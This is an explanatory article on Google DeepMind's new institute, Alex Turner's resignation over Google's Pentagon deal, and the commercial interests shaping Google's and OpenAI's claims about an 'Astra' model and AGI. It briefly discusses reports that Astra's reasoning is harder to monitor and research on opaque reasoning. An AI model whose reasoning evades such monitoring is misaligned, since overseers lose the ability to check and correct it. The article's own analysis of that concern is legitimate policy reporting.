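Alex Turner, a safety researcher who co-wrote the April 2025 paper, resigned from DeepMind and criticized it directly in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, which he published online as turntrout. He accused the lab of betraying its founding principles because its deal with the military didn't rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had spent months trying to prevent this. He wrote that he was hurt most by watching leading figures in AI ethics do nothing.

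Google had agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its technology. About 600 of its employees opposed the deal, according to Kanchwala in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. Turner and at least one other employee said publicly that they resigned because of it.

This evidence concerns a different kind of caution, since a lab can work hard to keep its models from deceiving people and still sell them to a customer who will use them dangerously. It doesn't favour OpenAI either, because the Future of Life Institute lists both companies among those that once banned military uses and now seek defence contracts. But a reader who had learned from the press that DeepMind was the responsible lab would want to know that some of its own safety staff disagreed.

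### What each company stands to gain

Google competes directly with OpenAI, and it was under pressure when the institute opened. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. Several senior researchers, including one of Gemini's leaders, had left for competitors. Hassabis had just stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), based on interviews with three current employees and one former employee, describes insiders wondering whether Google had lost its way.

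A company in that position benefits if people believe that its competitor's new model isn't AGI or has a dangerous design. It also benefits if the leaders slow down, because it gets time to catch up. If Phoenix was right that Shah and Dragan's essay criticises Astra's release, Google published an attack on a competitor's product on its own website, and it still stands to benefit despite the disclaimer about official views.

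OpenAI has a reason to encourage the opposite beliefs. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, says that an October 2025 restructuring agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware put OpenAI on the path to a stock market listing. Investors may well pay more for shares in a company that they think has built AGI. A listing also gives executives a reason to be careful, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Presenting "we're there" as a personal opinion may also reduce that risk.

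The agreement left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of the business and responsible for its mission of benefiting humanity. The critics object that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, where they have investors to think about. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, is one of the two who don't. The foundation appointed him on 9 September, six days after Astra's release. The site suspects the appointment was a publicity move, but the agreement required one like it by late October anyway, so the date alone is weak evidence of the motive.

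#### Why an interest is a reason to check

A person with something to gain from a claim might make it whether or not it is true, so hearing them make it is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is unusually hard to monitor. A neutral expert would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, so hearing it from the expert should raise the reader's estimate to 89%. A competitor might say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false, so hearing it from the competitor should raise the estimate only to 60%.

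The invented competitor's statement still raises the probability a little. Whether the speaker is Jensen Huang or Legg, the reader needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting him.

There is evidence in the dispute about readable reasoning. OpenAI itself reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, even though it had commercial reasons to prefer a better result. Shah had published his research on opaque serial depth before Astra came out, so he didn't invent the concern to attack the model. A strict standard could be awkward for Google too, because its own researchers calculated a very high upper limit for DiffusionGemma. Neither Legg's view that Astra falls short of OpenAI's definition of AGI nor Greg Brockman's view that AGI is here has comparable support yet.

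### How researchers received the institute

Researchers seem to have said little in public about the DeepMind Institute itself. Curi quoted two of its directors at the launch and no outside experts. The clearest reactions are to Hassabis's essay and date from July, before the institute republished it. Gary Marcus welcomed the proposal for a standards body.

A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, discusses the same proposal and Turner's resignation. It notes that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on conditions meant to prevent this kind of military use, and calls the outcome "a cautionary tale." The example matters because the institute also depends on Google's willingness to let people inside the company speak and act independently.

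An essay criticising Google's own decisions would be the most convincing sign that the directors welcome disagreement, as they say they do. None of the eleven titles the institute had published by 29 October mentions military use, the issue over which Turner and other Google employees had resigned.
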